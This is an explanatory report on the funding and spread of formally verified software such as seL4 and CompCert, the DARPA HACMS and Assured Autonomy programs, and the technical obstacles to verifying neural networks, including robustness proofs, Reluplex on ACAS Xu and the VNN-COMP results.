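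The Capstones should produce figures on cost and security by 2028, which can help tell the two apart. But DARPA is paying for part of the Capstones, so even good results won't show that the services want the method enough to buy it. It would be stronger evidence if a service wrote one of the upper levels into the contract for a new weapon and paid for the work from its own budget.

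## Did military demand create the science, and who else can use it?

The managers of HACMS expected civilians to benefit from it through military contracts. Fisher and colleagues hoped for "a virtuous cycle" that would start when military agencies required suppliers to prove their software correct. Companies would learn to produce these proofs to win contracts, and could then use the same skills to make safer insulin pumps and pacemakers. In 2011 a security researcher, Jerome Radcliffe, showed that he could hack his own insulin pump by radio and make it deliver the wrong dose.

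The cycle has barely started, because the Pentagon still doesn't routinely require proofs. Companies and governments outside the United States already use seL4, but it reached them by a different route that began in civilian research.

### Who paid for the proofs

seL4 and CompCert, the two projects that convinced DARPA that HACMS could work, both came from publicly funded civilian institutes. According to the seL4 Foundation's *History*, Gernot Heiser, Kevin Elphinstone and Gerwin Klein started the seL4 project in 2004. They wanted a verified kernel that was at most 10% slower than the fastest kernels of the time. NICTA, the center behind the project, got its money from Australia's communications ministry and the Australian Research Council. The team finished the proof of functional correctness on July 29, 2009. In Isabelle, people can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and the team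 had tracked its progress by counting the sorries that were left.

The first planned market for the verified kernel was also civilian. In Comms Business' *Open Kernel Labs and NICTA to deliver verified Microvisor*, the head of the company that meant to sell it named phone makers and mobile networks among the customers.

CompCert and its proof took about three person-years at INRIA, France's national institute for computer science, and Leroy published a paper on them in 2006. The seL4 team also built on other people's research. Trustworthy Systems' *Acknowledgements* thanks the developers of Isabelle, without whose work the proof "would not have been possible". It also thanks Verisoft, a German project that shared some of its verification technology.

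When seL4 became famous, some news sites reported that DARPA had paid for its development. Heiser corrected them in *Clarification on seL4 media reports* (2014), on his blog microkerneldude, explaining that seL4 was several years older than HACMS and had been a main reason for starting it.

American military money did arrive soon after the founding proof, at first in small amounts. Andronick and Klein, in *Formal System Verification for Trustworthy Embedded Systems*, report on a grant from the US Air Force's research office in Asia that paid for 60% of one full-time post for a year. They studied a device for people who work with several classified networks. Such people usually had a separate terminal for each network, so that no secrets could pass between them. The device let them use one terminal, and worked as follows:

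1. A large routing program, which includes Linux, connects the terminal to one network. Nobody has to trust this program, because it has no access to the other networks.
2. When the user asks for another network, a small manager program deletes the router and wipes its memory, along with any data left in the terminal's network card.
3. The manager starts a new router and connects it to the network that the user chose.

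Only the manager can ever reach more than one network. The security of the device therefore depends on about 1,500 lines of code in the manager and 7,500 in the kernel, not on the millions in Linux. The team had already built the device and used the grant to prove that a high-level model of it keeps the networks apart. HACMS later divided the software on its aircraft the same way, with Linux in a partition and a small amount of trusted code outside it.

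A larger Air Force grant ran for 27 months from June 2010. Andronick, Klein and Murray (2012) state that it partly funded the integrity proof and a confidentiality proof covering about 98% of the kernel. *seL4 from general purpose to proof information flow enforcement*, which completed the confidentiality proof, credits NICTA's civilian funders and a US Army contract. Civilian funders therefore paid for the founding proof, and the security proofs had both civilian and military funding.

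DARPA's money went mainly into making the kernel useful. It paid for the Ivory language, the eChronos operating system, tools that analyze a vehicle's architecture, and installing all this on real aircraft and attacking it. During HACMS the seL4 team began to extend the proofs from ARM to other processors, starting with Intel's. In December 2014 DARPA invited small American companies to build secure components for seL4. Gernot Heiser (2014) took this as an attempt to develop an ecosystem around the kernel.

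Funding has come from several countries since then. The table includes the sponsors of the later proofs, as named by Trustworthy Systems and Proofcraft's *News* (2026).

| Work | Who paid |
|---|---|
| seL4's design and functional correctness proof, 2004–2009 | Australia, through NICTA |
| CompCert | France, through INRIA |
| seL4's integrity and confidentiality proofs, 2010–2013 | Australia, with grants and contracts from the US Air Force and Army |
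| Ivory, eChronos and the secured aircraft, 2012–2017 | DARPA |
| Confidentiality proof for RISC-V processors | Australian Research Council |
| Confidentiality proof for 64-bit ARM processors, 2026 | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre |
| Proofs for machines that run a separate kernel on each core, under way | Germany's Cyberagentur, a federal agency for security research |
| Proof of the real-time kernel for 64-bit ARM, planned | DARPA |

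### The Orange Book

The Pentagon had tried to create a market for verified software once before. The attempt grew out of a security problem that appeared in the 1960s, when computers began to serve many users at once. An Air Force panel estimated in 1972 that the service was losing $100 million a year because it couldn't safely keep information of different secrecy levels on one machine.

Military and intelligence agencies paid for much of the early research on using mathematical proof to make software secure. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes a series of government grants to SRI International, a research institute in California, whose staff worked on an automatic theorem prover and a Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS). The PSOS design alone filled a 400-page specification. In 1980, after seven years, the researchers suggested that the initials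 might stand for "potentially secure operating system", because most of the proofs were still missing. DARPA funded a team at UCLA, which also left most of its proofs unfinished. The seL4 team later took the same basic approach as the UCLA team, so military money did help create the field their proof depended on.

In the late 1970s the Pentagon decided to stop paying contractors to build secure systems and instead grade the products that computer companies sold to everyone. Lipner (2015), who had reviewed the grading rules, recounts this in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. The rules came out in August 1983 in an orange cover and sorted products into seven classes, from D up to A1. For A1, a company had to write a formal specification of its system and verify the design. Earlier drafts had a still higher class, A2, which required formal verification of the source code. The final version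 mentioned this only as a possibility "beyond A1".

The officials behind the Orange Book expected much the same cycle as Fisher and colleagues did 34 years later. They thought companies would enter at C2, a modest class that suited existing products, and move to higher classes as demand for security grew. Most companies never moved up very far. Lipner's table lists 76 completed evaluations from 1984 to 1998, including repeat evaluations of some products. Thirty-two were at C2, 28 were at B1, the next class up, and only four were at A1.

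Digital Equipment Corporation, then a leading computer maker, developed a security kernel for its VAX computers but cancelled the evaluation in 1990 because too few customers wanted the product. IBM built a system for class B2 and gave it to a consulting firm instead of continuing to sell it. The government bought few high-security systems, and by the late 1980s officials were promoting the lower class C2 instead, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Lipner finds it hard to call the attempt to create a large supply of high-assurance systems "anything but failure". He sees a stronger case that the Orange Book got ordinary products to include basic security controls.

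Besides facing weak demand, companies couldn't predict what would pass because evaluators kept reinterpreting the rules. The Orange Book also concentrated on keeping classified information away from people without clearance, which most businesses had no need to do. Even the military found the required controls awkward. In one Navy email experiment, a system that followed the standard model of secrecy levels was almost unusable.

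The Pentagon's current assurance levels could fail in a similar way, with most contractors staying at the lowest ones. But code-level proof of a useful kernel is now possible, as it was not under the Orange Book. The paper that completed seL4's confidentiality proof describes the result as accomplishing "a 30-year stated research goal of the field". American defense agencies had set that goal and paid for the first attempts, but the team that reached it worked at an Australian civilian institute.

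### Why outsiders could use the results

Digital built its kernel in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, on a computer not connected to the company's network. The US government classed some theorem provers as military equipment for export control. MacKenzie and Pottinger recall that computer-security researchers had asked why a system's details should be kept secret if the system is proved secure.

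HACMS favored publishing source code, as researchers did. Its threat model assumed that attackers already had the code, so publishing it gave away little. Boeing's helicopter software stayed restricted, but university groups without security clearances had developed the tools for it on the open quadcopter.

Civilians also faced this threat. Cofer and colleagues based their security requirements on public lists of common attacks and software weaknesses. In 2015, while HACMS was running, two researchers remotely disabled the transmission of a Jeep on a highway, which led to a recall of 1.4 million vehicles. A carmaker can use a defense against that kind of attack but has no use for a system that separates secret from top-secret files.

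None of this would have helped much if seL4 had stayed proprietary. By 2014 it belonged to General Dynamics, an American defense contractor, and the seL4 Foundation says its proprietary status held back adoption. General Dynamics and NICTA released the code and proofs on July 29, 2014, five years to the day after the original proof was finished. iTnews' *NICTA open sources seL4 secure OS* reports that the kernel and its proofs were released under a license that lets anyone use and change them but requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the changes. The accompanying libraries had a more permissive license. Computerworld's *NICTA pushes seL4 microkernel beyond drones* described the release as a way to take the kernel beyond military use.

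### Who uses seL4 now

The seL4 Foundation has looked after the kernel since April 2020. Its founding members included the self-driving car company Ghost Locomotion and the German security firm HENSOLDT Cyber. The best-documented product that uses seL4 is the AltoCrypt Stick, a small USB encryption device from the Australian company Penten. Data61's *seL4 developers launch open source foundation to enable safer, more secure computer* explains that seL4 let Penten use ordinary commercial components instead of custom government chips. This was valuable because Australia doesn't manufacture high-tech electronics. UNSW's *Trustworthy Systems* says that several defense forces use the device. In 2022, iTnews' *Latest News* reported that a research center in the United Arab Emirates was putting seL4 on drones and phones.

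The British government has been a steady supporter of seL4. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises the public and companies on security, but it is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The NCSC began studying seL4 in 2016. According to an seL4 Summit abstract by "Adam W", it has since invested in the kernel's development and built products and systems on it. Proofcraft credits the NCSC with supporting the confidentiality proof for 64-bit ARM. Anyone can now use that proof, including companies that would never work for an intelligence agency.

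Governments and armed forces still account for much of this use, though. seL4 has spread more successfully between countries than from military to medical products. Heiser wrote in 2014 that he would like seL4 to secure pacemakers, but there seems to be no public example of a pacemaker or insulin pump that runs on it.

Civilian law may do more than military contracts to spread formal verification. Fisher and colleagues expected that full proof would stay too expensive for some industries unless regulators, courts or insurers gave companies a reason to pay for it. They noted that society has rarely held software makers responsible for flaws in their code.

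The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU, and will apply in full from December 2027. The EU has ordered 41 supporting technical standards, and authorities will presume that a product complies with the law if it follows the relevant one. June Andronick of Proofcraft writes in her summit abstract that the draft standard for operating systems, EN 304 626, originally didn't mention formal verification. The makers of a verified kernel would have had to supply weaker evidence as well, such as a scan of the code for memory errors, even though their proof already ruled out such errors.

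Andronick proposed three additions, under which formal verification would establish functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality. The drafters accepted all three, although the standard was not yet final when she wrote. seL4 has these properties, and Andronick's company sells proofs about it, so she has a commercial interest in the change. The change is still reasonable, because it removes a penalty for providing better evidence. The additions seem to give companies credit for a proof without requiring every company to produce one. Medical devices come under separate EU rules, so the act won't bring verified software to pacemakers by itself.

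### Whom the proofs protect

A pacemaker company that copied the HACMS aircraft would also be missing an important requirement, because the aircraft team treated every order from an authorized user as legitimate. The team therefore concentrated on whether each message was well-formed and whether the encryption could distinguish real commands from false ones.

If an operator with the right key ordered the helicopter to fly into a crowded market, all the proved security properties would still hold. The message would be authentic and correctly formatted, no program would touch memory that it shouldn't, and the kernel would keep every partition separate. A geofence would help only if someone had set its boundary to exclude the market. The proofs protect the operator's control of the helicopter, so they protect bystanders from hijackers but not from the operator.

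This is a sensible choice for a military customer. A commander might want to crash a drone to keep an enemy from capturing it, and engineers can't foresee every case. But a medical device needs different rules. A nurse who types 50 units of insulin instead of 5 is an authorized user, but the pump should still question or refuse the order. Someone has to write that limit into the specification and decide who may override it. A company with HACMS experience would know how to keep strangers out of the pump, but it would need doctors to tell it which doses are dangerous.

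The restriction comes from the requirements, not the mathematics. Carnegie Mellon's monitor, also part of HACMS, stopped even a malicious operator from driving a ground robot into an obstacle. But if the military funded AI safety research with the aircraft team's requirements, it might get systems that reliably obey their commanders and offer no guarantee to anyone else.

### Would it have happened without the military?

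Without HACMS, seL4 and CompCert would still have existed, with their main proofs complete. There was also some civilian demand. Leroy and others were already working on using CompCert for flight control software in 2011, and companies such as Facebook and Amazon adopted cheaper formal methods for commercial reasons. The field would probably have existed without the early military grants, because academic computer scientists had their own reasons to study program proofs. By 1968 many of them believed software development was in crisis.

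But a proof protects people only if the verified software is used, and the military contributed more to that use than to the proof. The plan to sell the verified kernel for phones did not lead to wide adoption. The seL4 Foundation says HACMS was the first demonstration of the kernel's practical importance. The Foundation has an interest in promoting that success, but it is hard to name a civilian customer who would have paid for a new operating system, new programming languages and a helicopter for security testers to attack. A medical company could have tested seL4 on a pump at much lower cost, but apparently none did.

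Civilian funding was also less dependable than it looked in 2009. Data61, which had taken over NICTA's seL4 group, dropped the group in 2021, and the University of New South Wales gave it six months of funding to keep going, iTnews reported. Some of the researchers had left to found Proofcraft, whose recent work on the proofs has relied on funding from DARPA, the NCSC and the Cyberagentur. Without defense and security agencies, the original proof would probably still be famous, but fewer processors would have an up-to-date version of it.

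Military research funding has a better record in formal verification than military purchasing. Grants and contracts helped start the field in the 1970s, and later paid for extensions to seL4's proofs and a demonstration that the kernel could protect an aircraft. The Orange Book relied on a promise of future sales, and companies abandoned its top classes when the sales didn't come. Fisher and colleagues' cycle depends on the same kind of promise. So far, civilians have benefited from HACMS mostly through published code and proofs, which they could use without waiting for the Pentagon to buy anything.

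## Why are learned systems so much harder to verify than programs?

HACMS dealt with code that people had written. In August 2017, four months after its final demonstration, DARPA introduced a program for systems with learned components, whose behavior comes from training rather than written rules. In *Assured Autonomy*, Neema (2017) compared two braking systems. In one, the driver presses a pedal that controls the brakes electronically. In the other, a neural network processes camera images of the road and applies the brakes to avoid a collision. According to his slides, engineers can provide safety assurance for the first but not the second, and the best existing methods were "applicable only to non-learning systems operating in well-characterized environments".

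Five conditions had made seL4 provable:

- Its developers could write down what the kernel must do.
- They designed the code and the proof together.
- The system came apart into pieces that interact only through known channels.
- Security depended on a small core.
- The developers could describe the core's environment, meaning the processor and the programs that run on it.

A typical neural network falls short on all five. The lack of a specification is the most serious problem, because without one there is nothing to prove, however good the tools become.

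### The specification gap

The zone function takes two numbers, and its specification defines which pairs lie inside the zone. A pedestrian detector might take a picture of a million pixels, each with three color values. Its specification would have to define which combinations of those three million numbers show a pedestrian.

Dictionary definitions don't help much in specifying what a pedestrian is. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from Merriam-Webster's "a person going on foot" and suggests that "person" may be closer to what engineers intend, since a car should also stop for someone in a wheelchair. But neither wording defines a pedestrian in terms of pixels, which are the system's input. One could try to define a pedestrian as something with a head, a torso, arms and legs. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) calls this a grounding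 problem, because it defines one concept nobody can specify in terms of four others with the same problem. *CAMUS* (2019) adds that a usable definition would also have to allow for the weather, the light and the camera angle.

The gap is wider for some learned systems than for others. It is narrower in chess, where the rules define a win exactly, and in keeping aircraft apart, where the distance between two aircraft is a single number. The gap is widest in perception and language, where engineers turned to learning largely because nobody could write the rules.

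"Harmless answer" is at least as hard to define as "pedestrian". The same instructions for handling a pathogen may be harmless in a hospital laboratory and dangerous elsewhere, so the text alone doesn't determine whether an answer is harmless. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) accept in *BEAVER* that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. Any proof about it therefore has to use a substitute.

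### What researchers prove instead

The most common substitute is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. Let f(x) be the answer for picture x. The network is robust at x, for changes of up to ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in which no color value differs from x by more than ε.

If color values run from 0 to 255, ε might be 2 or 8, a change a person would hardly notice. This specification is precise and doesn't require defining a pedestrian. It also rules out a real kind of attack, in which someone makes tiny changes to a picture to fool the network.

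But a robust network can still be wrong. A network that calls every picture a cat is perfectly robust. Researchers therefore start from pictures that people have labeled and prove that the network gives the right label for each one and for everything near it. The proof covers only those pictures and the ones near them, and a new picture from a car's camera will almost certainly not be among them.

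Another approach is to put a simulator into the specification, as *CAMUS* proposes. A simulator draws each picture from explicit settings, such as the number of pedestrians and where they stand, so the specification can refer to the settings instead of the pixels. For example, it can require the network to report a pedestrian whenever the settings place one in front of the car. The proof would cover every street the simulator can draw, but somebody would still have to judge whether real streets look like the simulated ones.

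The safeNLP benchmark applies a similar substitution to language. One of its tasks concerns chatbots that must disclose they are machines when a user asks. The researchers collected such questions, generated rephrasings of each, and used a language model to turn every sentence into a list of 30 numbers. They drew a box around the lists for each question and its rephrasings. A verifier has to prove that a small network recognizes everything in the box as the same kind of question. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers or any rephrasing that falls outside the box.

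Wadhwa and colleagues used a different substitute, a checker that accepts or rejects a finished answer. The checker can be a simple text search, a program that looks for insecure code, or another learned model. Their tool, BEAVER, calculates limits on the probability that a language model's answer to one prompt will pass. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assign a probability to each possible next token, so the tool can explore the possible answers as a branching tree. Suppose a user asks for someone's private email address. After a few steps, the tool might have found refusals with a total probability of 70%, answers that reveal the address with 10%, and unfinished answers with 20%. The true chance of an acceptable answer is between 70% and 90%. The tool narrows this range by always extending the most probable unfinished answer.

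This method works on models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) because it runs them normally on one prompt at a time instead of analyzing all prompts together. Wadhwa and colleagues extend it to many prompts by sampling, which gives statistical confidence but not proof. For every task and model they tried, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of a set of adversarial prompts were "risky", meaning that the chance of an acceptable answer was below a chosen threshold. These results are useful, especially for showing that a model is unsafe, but they depend on the checker. If the checker is itself a neural network, a pass shows only that this network classified the answers as acceptable.

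### How a proof about a network works

For tasks that do have a clear specification, the difficulty lies in the proof. A neural network is a long formula made of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs, multiplied by weights that training has set, and passes the sum through a fixed function. Verification research has mostly used ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Consider a network with one input and two units:

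y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Suppose x can be any number from 0 to 2, and the specification requires that y never exceed 1.5.

The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which works out a range for each unit separately. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1, so the difference is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2. This range is valid, but it doesn't prove that y ≤ 1.5 because the method doesn't account for both units receiving the same x. The first unit reaches 2 only when x = 2, and then the second unit's value is 1, not 0.

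Splitting the problem at x = 1, where the second unit switches on, solves this:

- From 0 to 1, the second unit is off, so y = x, which lies between 0 and 1.
- From 1 to 2, both units are on, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

So y always lies between 0 and 1, which proves the property. Splitting helps because each case has only a linear formula, in which the two copies of x can cancel out.

The first unit didn't need a split, because x is never negative. The second was undecided, meaning it could be on or off within the permitted range. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so ten can produce 1,024 cases and 300 can produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The repaired zone function needed only two cases because a programmer had arranged the code that way, whereas nobody arranges the cases in a trained network.

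Modern verifiers avoid many of these splits by drawing straight lines above and below each undecided unit, a method that Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain. In the example, ReLU(x − 1) is never below the line λ(x − 1), for any slope λ from 0 to 1. Since y is x minus this unit, it follows that

y ≤ x − λ(x − 1).

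A slope of 0 gives y ≤ x, which does not prove the property because x can be as large as 2, but a slope of 1 gives y ≤ 1, which proves it without any split. The verifier improves the slopes in small steps, much as training improves weights, and splits units only if the lines are still too loose. Combining bounds with splitting in this way is called branch and bound.

Straight-line bounds preserve information about how each unit depends on the original input, whereas interval arithmetic loses it at every layer. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of the straight-line calculations with intervals to save memory, the resulting bounds moved by up to 6 in a network labeled 256×4 and by almost 800 in a deeper one labeled 256×6. They were still valid, but far too wide to be of much use.

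### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) were the first to verify neural networks large enough for a realistic aircraft system, using a method called Reluplex. Earlier dedicated tools had managed perhaps 20 units. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It allows temporary mismatches between units' inputs and outputs, repairs these one by one, and splits a unit into separate cases only after repairing it several times. The researchers found that splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

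They also proved that answering such questions about ReLU networks is NP-complete, by showing how to turn a SAT problem into a network. Take the condition "a or b or c", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The formula

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c))

equals 1 if at least one of the three is true, and 0 otherwise. A network can compute this for every condition in a SAT problem and add up the results. The total equals the number of conditions only when all of them are satisfied. A method that quickly answered every question about networks would therefore solve every SAT problem quickly too, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

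This result is only weak evidence that networks are hard to verify in practice. SAT is also NP-complete, yet SAT solvers had become good enough by 2012 to help justify HACMS. In theory, programs are even harder to verify than networks, because Turing proved that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will stop. A ReLU network always finishes, and Reluplex would eventually answer any question about it that uses linear inequalities. Programs are easier in practice because programmers give them a structure that a proof can follow.

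Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The original version looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Engineers replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five options: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed.

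These inputs are physical quantities, so the researchers could write specifications that meant something to a pilot. They tested ten, including these:

| Situation | Required behavior | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft directly ahead (two versions) | Never advise "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left | Advise a strong right turn | Proved for the one network tested |
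| Other aircraft distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| Similar to the previous case | "Clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | False for 35 networks |
| Large vertical separation | Never advise a strong turn | No answer for the one network tested |
| Large vertical separation, after advising a weak left turn | Advise "clear of conflict" or another weak left turn | False for the one network tested |

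The 35 failures came from the specification. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the other aircraft is far away, and the researchers learned that this was acceptable. The HACMS Red Team also found mismatched specifications, and here the mismatch appeared even though the inputs were simple. The failure in the last row was a real error, which the researchers planned to fix by retraining the network.

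The proofs were slow. The 41 proofs about the distant, slower aircraft took about four and a half days in total. The size of the permitted region also greatly affected proof time. For one input, proving robustness took six seconds when each value could change by up to 0.01, and four hours when it could change by up to 0.1.

Even a complete set of these proofs would have established only what the networks advise. Someone would still have to prove that following the advice prevents collisions, which Katz and colleagues left for later work.

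### The state of the art in 2026

ACAS Xu is now a routine test in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for network verifiers. It accounts for 186 of the problems, each with a limit of 116 seconds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, came second with 3,108 solved. Thirteen tools entered, compared with eight teams the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

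The problems behind the 94% success rate aren't a fair sample of the networks that people use, so the rate doesn't show that network verification is nearly solved. A set of problems enters the main track only if at least half of the participants vote for it, and some of the competing teams also propose problems. They often simplify the networks so that verifiers can handle them. The set on vision transformers, which have the same basic design as most language models, contains two networks with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Their creators reduced the number of layers and replaced one standard operation with another. The two networks label only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly.

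The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters. It appears in only 18 problems, and some of these allow just one pixel to change. Leading AI companies don't usually publish the sizes of their models, but Kimi K2, an openly available Chinese model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. The gap in difficulty may be wider than this ratio suggests. When only one pixel can change, most units are already decided, so the proof can be easy even for a large network, whereas a safety property of a language model would have to cover a huge variety of prompts.

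The proofs are also less trustworthy than those for seL4. Most network verifiers report an answer without a proof that a small checker could examine, so users have to trust the whole tool. The competition organizers marked 94 answers from one established verifier and 58 from another as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, although the winner had only one. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers, so a property that holds by a tiny margin in the verifier's calculations might fail when the network runs. Ladner and colleagues would like to eventually require proofs that other programs can check.

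Verification research on language models has reached GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first verification of the outputs of its 124-million-parameter version. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the researchers checked whether its output stays the same when all these numbers shift slightly. By their calibration, the shifts were 3% to 7% as large as those needed to turn a token into its nearest neighbor, so the certified region contains no other sentence, not even one with a single word replaced. For the deeper layers, they also used an estimate from samples, doubled for safety, because a fully proved limit would have been looser. The result for the whole model therefore rests partly on sampling, though attacks found no counterexample.

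Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked with models of up to about two billion parameters, but only one layer at a time, and they write that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". They also found that replacing one word in a sentence with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token in 21% of cases, so no verifier could prove that its predictions are robust to synonyms in general. It isn't clear that they should be, since a different next word can be just as good. Robustness makes some sense as a substitute specification for recognizing stop signs in pictures, but much less for holding a conversation.

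### A design without a designer

Faster verifiers would help with larger networks, but the seL4 proof also depended on how the developers built the kernel. They could change the kernel or its specifications whenever a step of the proof failed.

Training adjusts all of a network's weights to reduce errors on a set of examples, and nobody chooses a particular weight for a reason. A verifier can find an input that makes the network misbehave, which is valuable, but it can't point to a faulty line of code. Engineers usually add the failure to the training data and train again, hoping the network also learns to handle similar cases.

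Neural networks don't divide into meaningful parts. The HACMS team could write a contract for the crypto component because everyone knew what it was for. One could split a network into two components, but nobody could say what the first should guarantee to the second. Ladner and Althoff describe the units in language models as densely entangled, each responding to unrelated inputs.

HACMS kept its critical core small by confining untrusted software, such as the helicopter's camera program, to partitions. Partitions also protect against a learned component whose job isn't critical. But in Neema's automatic braking system, the network may be the only part of the car that can detect a pedestrian. Even if a partition stops the network from overwriting the brake software, the car could still fail to brake because the network missed a pedestrian. Engineers can add a run-time monitor, but it needs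 reliable information from another source.

### Retraining and a changing world

Retraining a network usually changes its weights throughout, so a proof about the old network does not apply to the new one. Fixing the error in the ACAS Xu network could have broken a property it had satisfied, so the researchers would have had to check every property again. Some systems also keep learning in operation, so a proof about them could be out of date within minutes.

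Network verifiers partly offset this problem by running automatically, whereas people had to repair seL4's proof by hand when the kernel's code changed. At 116 seconds per problem, all 186 ACAS Xu checks take no more than six hours. Rechecking a small network after retraining therefore takes some computer time. Retraining is a serious obstacle mainly for networks so large that even the first proof was barely possible.

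A proof can also lose its value when the world changes and the network doesn't. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) expresses the verification task as

E, M ⊨ P

which means that system M has property P in environment E. For seL4, the environment consisted of a processor and any programs at all, including malicious ones. The developers could afford to assume the worst because a kernel can refuse every request that it shouldn't grant. A self-driving car can't do the same. If other drivers might do anything at any moment, no way of driving is safe, and the only provably safe car is one that stays in the garage.

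The car's designers therefore need realistic assumptions about other people, which are much harder to justify. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists modeling the environment first among five challenges for the field, partly because the environment includes humans. *VERIFAI* (2019) gives the example of city traffic, where it is hard to know who is on the road, let alone what they intend to do.

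How much a change in the world matters depends on what the proof covers. The ACAS Xu properties hold for whole ranges of distances, angles and speeds, so they still hold under new traffic patterns as long as the aircraft stay within those ranges. A proof of robustness around last year's street pictures doesn't cover a new type of electric scooter. After the first phase of its program on learned systems, DARPA still listed robustness to environmental changes as future work in *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020).

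### Building systems that are easier to verify

Some researchers respond to these obstacles by designing systems that are easier to verify, much as the seL4 developers did. They have tried smaller networks, training networks to be verifiable, and replacing networks with programs.

**Smaller networks** work well for controlling machines. The cersyve problems in VNN-COMP cover nine control tasks in which two to six numbers describe the machine's state. Each network has at most a few thousand parameters and includes a model of how the machine moves. The verifier has to show that a machine starting in a safe state stays safe, for every state within set limits rather than only near a few examples. Such a proof is much closer to a HACMS proof than a robustness proof is. It also covers the step that was missing for ACAS Xu, from the controller's decisions to their consequences, provided that the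 model of the machine's motion is accurate. However, networks this small can't handle tasks such as holding a conversation or understanding a busy street.

Training for verifiability rewards a network for being easy to prove robust as well as for being right, but it makes the network less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University contributed some of the best such networks to the 2026 competition. They were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories that ordinary networks label correctly more than 95% of the time. When color values could change by up to 2 out of 255, one of his networks labeled 83.5% of the pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that the answer was both right and robust for 66.0%. For changes of up to 8, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. A network that mislabels about two pictures in five would be unsafe in a car, even if many of its other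 answers were proven robust.

Ladner and Althoff had more success with a narrower aim. Researchers often train a simpler network to stand in for part of a language model, then use the stand-in to explain what the model is doing. Training with verification in mind reduced the proven limit on the difference between GPT-2 and one such stand-in by about 90%. But only two or three of the 20 strongest features in the stand-in's explanation were certain to stay among the strongest when the wording changed.

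The most direct way to restore the conditions HACMS had would be to replace the network with a program. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, extracts the part of a transformer that performs a particular task and uses a solver to check claims about it, such as whether it computes the same function as a simpler description. The checks cover a finite set of inputs for each task. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) looks for exact correspondences between types of transformer and simple abstract machines that mathematicians understand well. *Spec2Weights* (2026) has a language model write a network's weights from a specification, so the specification exists before the network, the reverse of the usual order.

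Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, goes further in *Provably Safe AI*, arguing that people should drop their "obsession" with automatically deploying powerful neural networks. They could instead use the networks to discover algorithms and write code, then verify and run that code. The network itself wouldn't need a proof because it wouldn't be in the finished product.

Extracting a readable program from a trained network could work well for an autopilot, a file parser or a messaging app, because people can write down what the software should do. It helps less with perception and language, where that is harder. Engineers could inspect a program extracted from a pedestrian detector, divide it into parts and perhaps find mistakes they would never have found in the weights, but to prove it correct they would still have to specify what counts as a pedestrian.

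## What has defense research done for learned systems, and does it reach loss of control?

DARPA's Assured Autonomy program aimed to give vehicles with learned components some of the assurance that HACMS had given to ordinary code. Under an approach DARPA calls continual assurance, engineers would provisionally show that a system was safe during design, then keep checking and updating that judgment in operation, because both the system and its surroundings could change. According to DARPA, existing methods assumed that a system stops learning once it enters service. DARPA used military vehicles as test cases but planned to publish the tools for commercial companies as well.

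The first phase lasted 18 months. In 2020 DARPA reported progress on three vehicles:

- Boeing worked with the University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT on an aircraft that steers itself along a runway.
- HRL Laboratories worked with an Army research center on an off-road vehicle. A learned component sorted laser measurements into ground and obstacles, and a monitor measured how far the vehicle strayed from a mathematical model.
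- Northrop Grumman worked with Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania on an undersea vehicle that inspected equipment on the seafloor without a map of the area.

The aircraft has the most detailed public record.

### An aircraft that follows a painted line

Boeing's steering system used a neural network called TaxiNet. According to *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), the network has 24 layers. It takes a picture of the taxiway and returns the aircraft's distance from the centerline in meters and the angle between its nose and the line in degrees. A hand-coded controller turns these numbers into steering commands.

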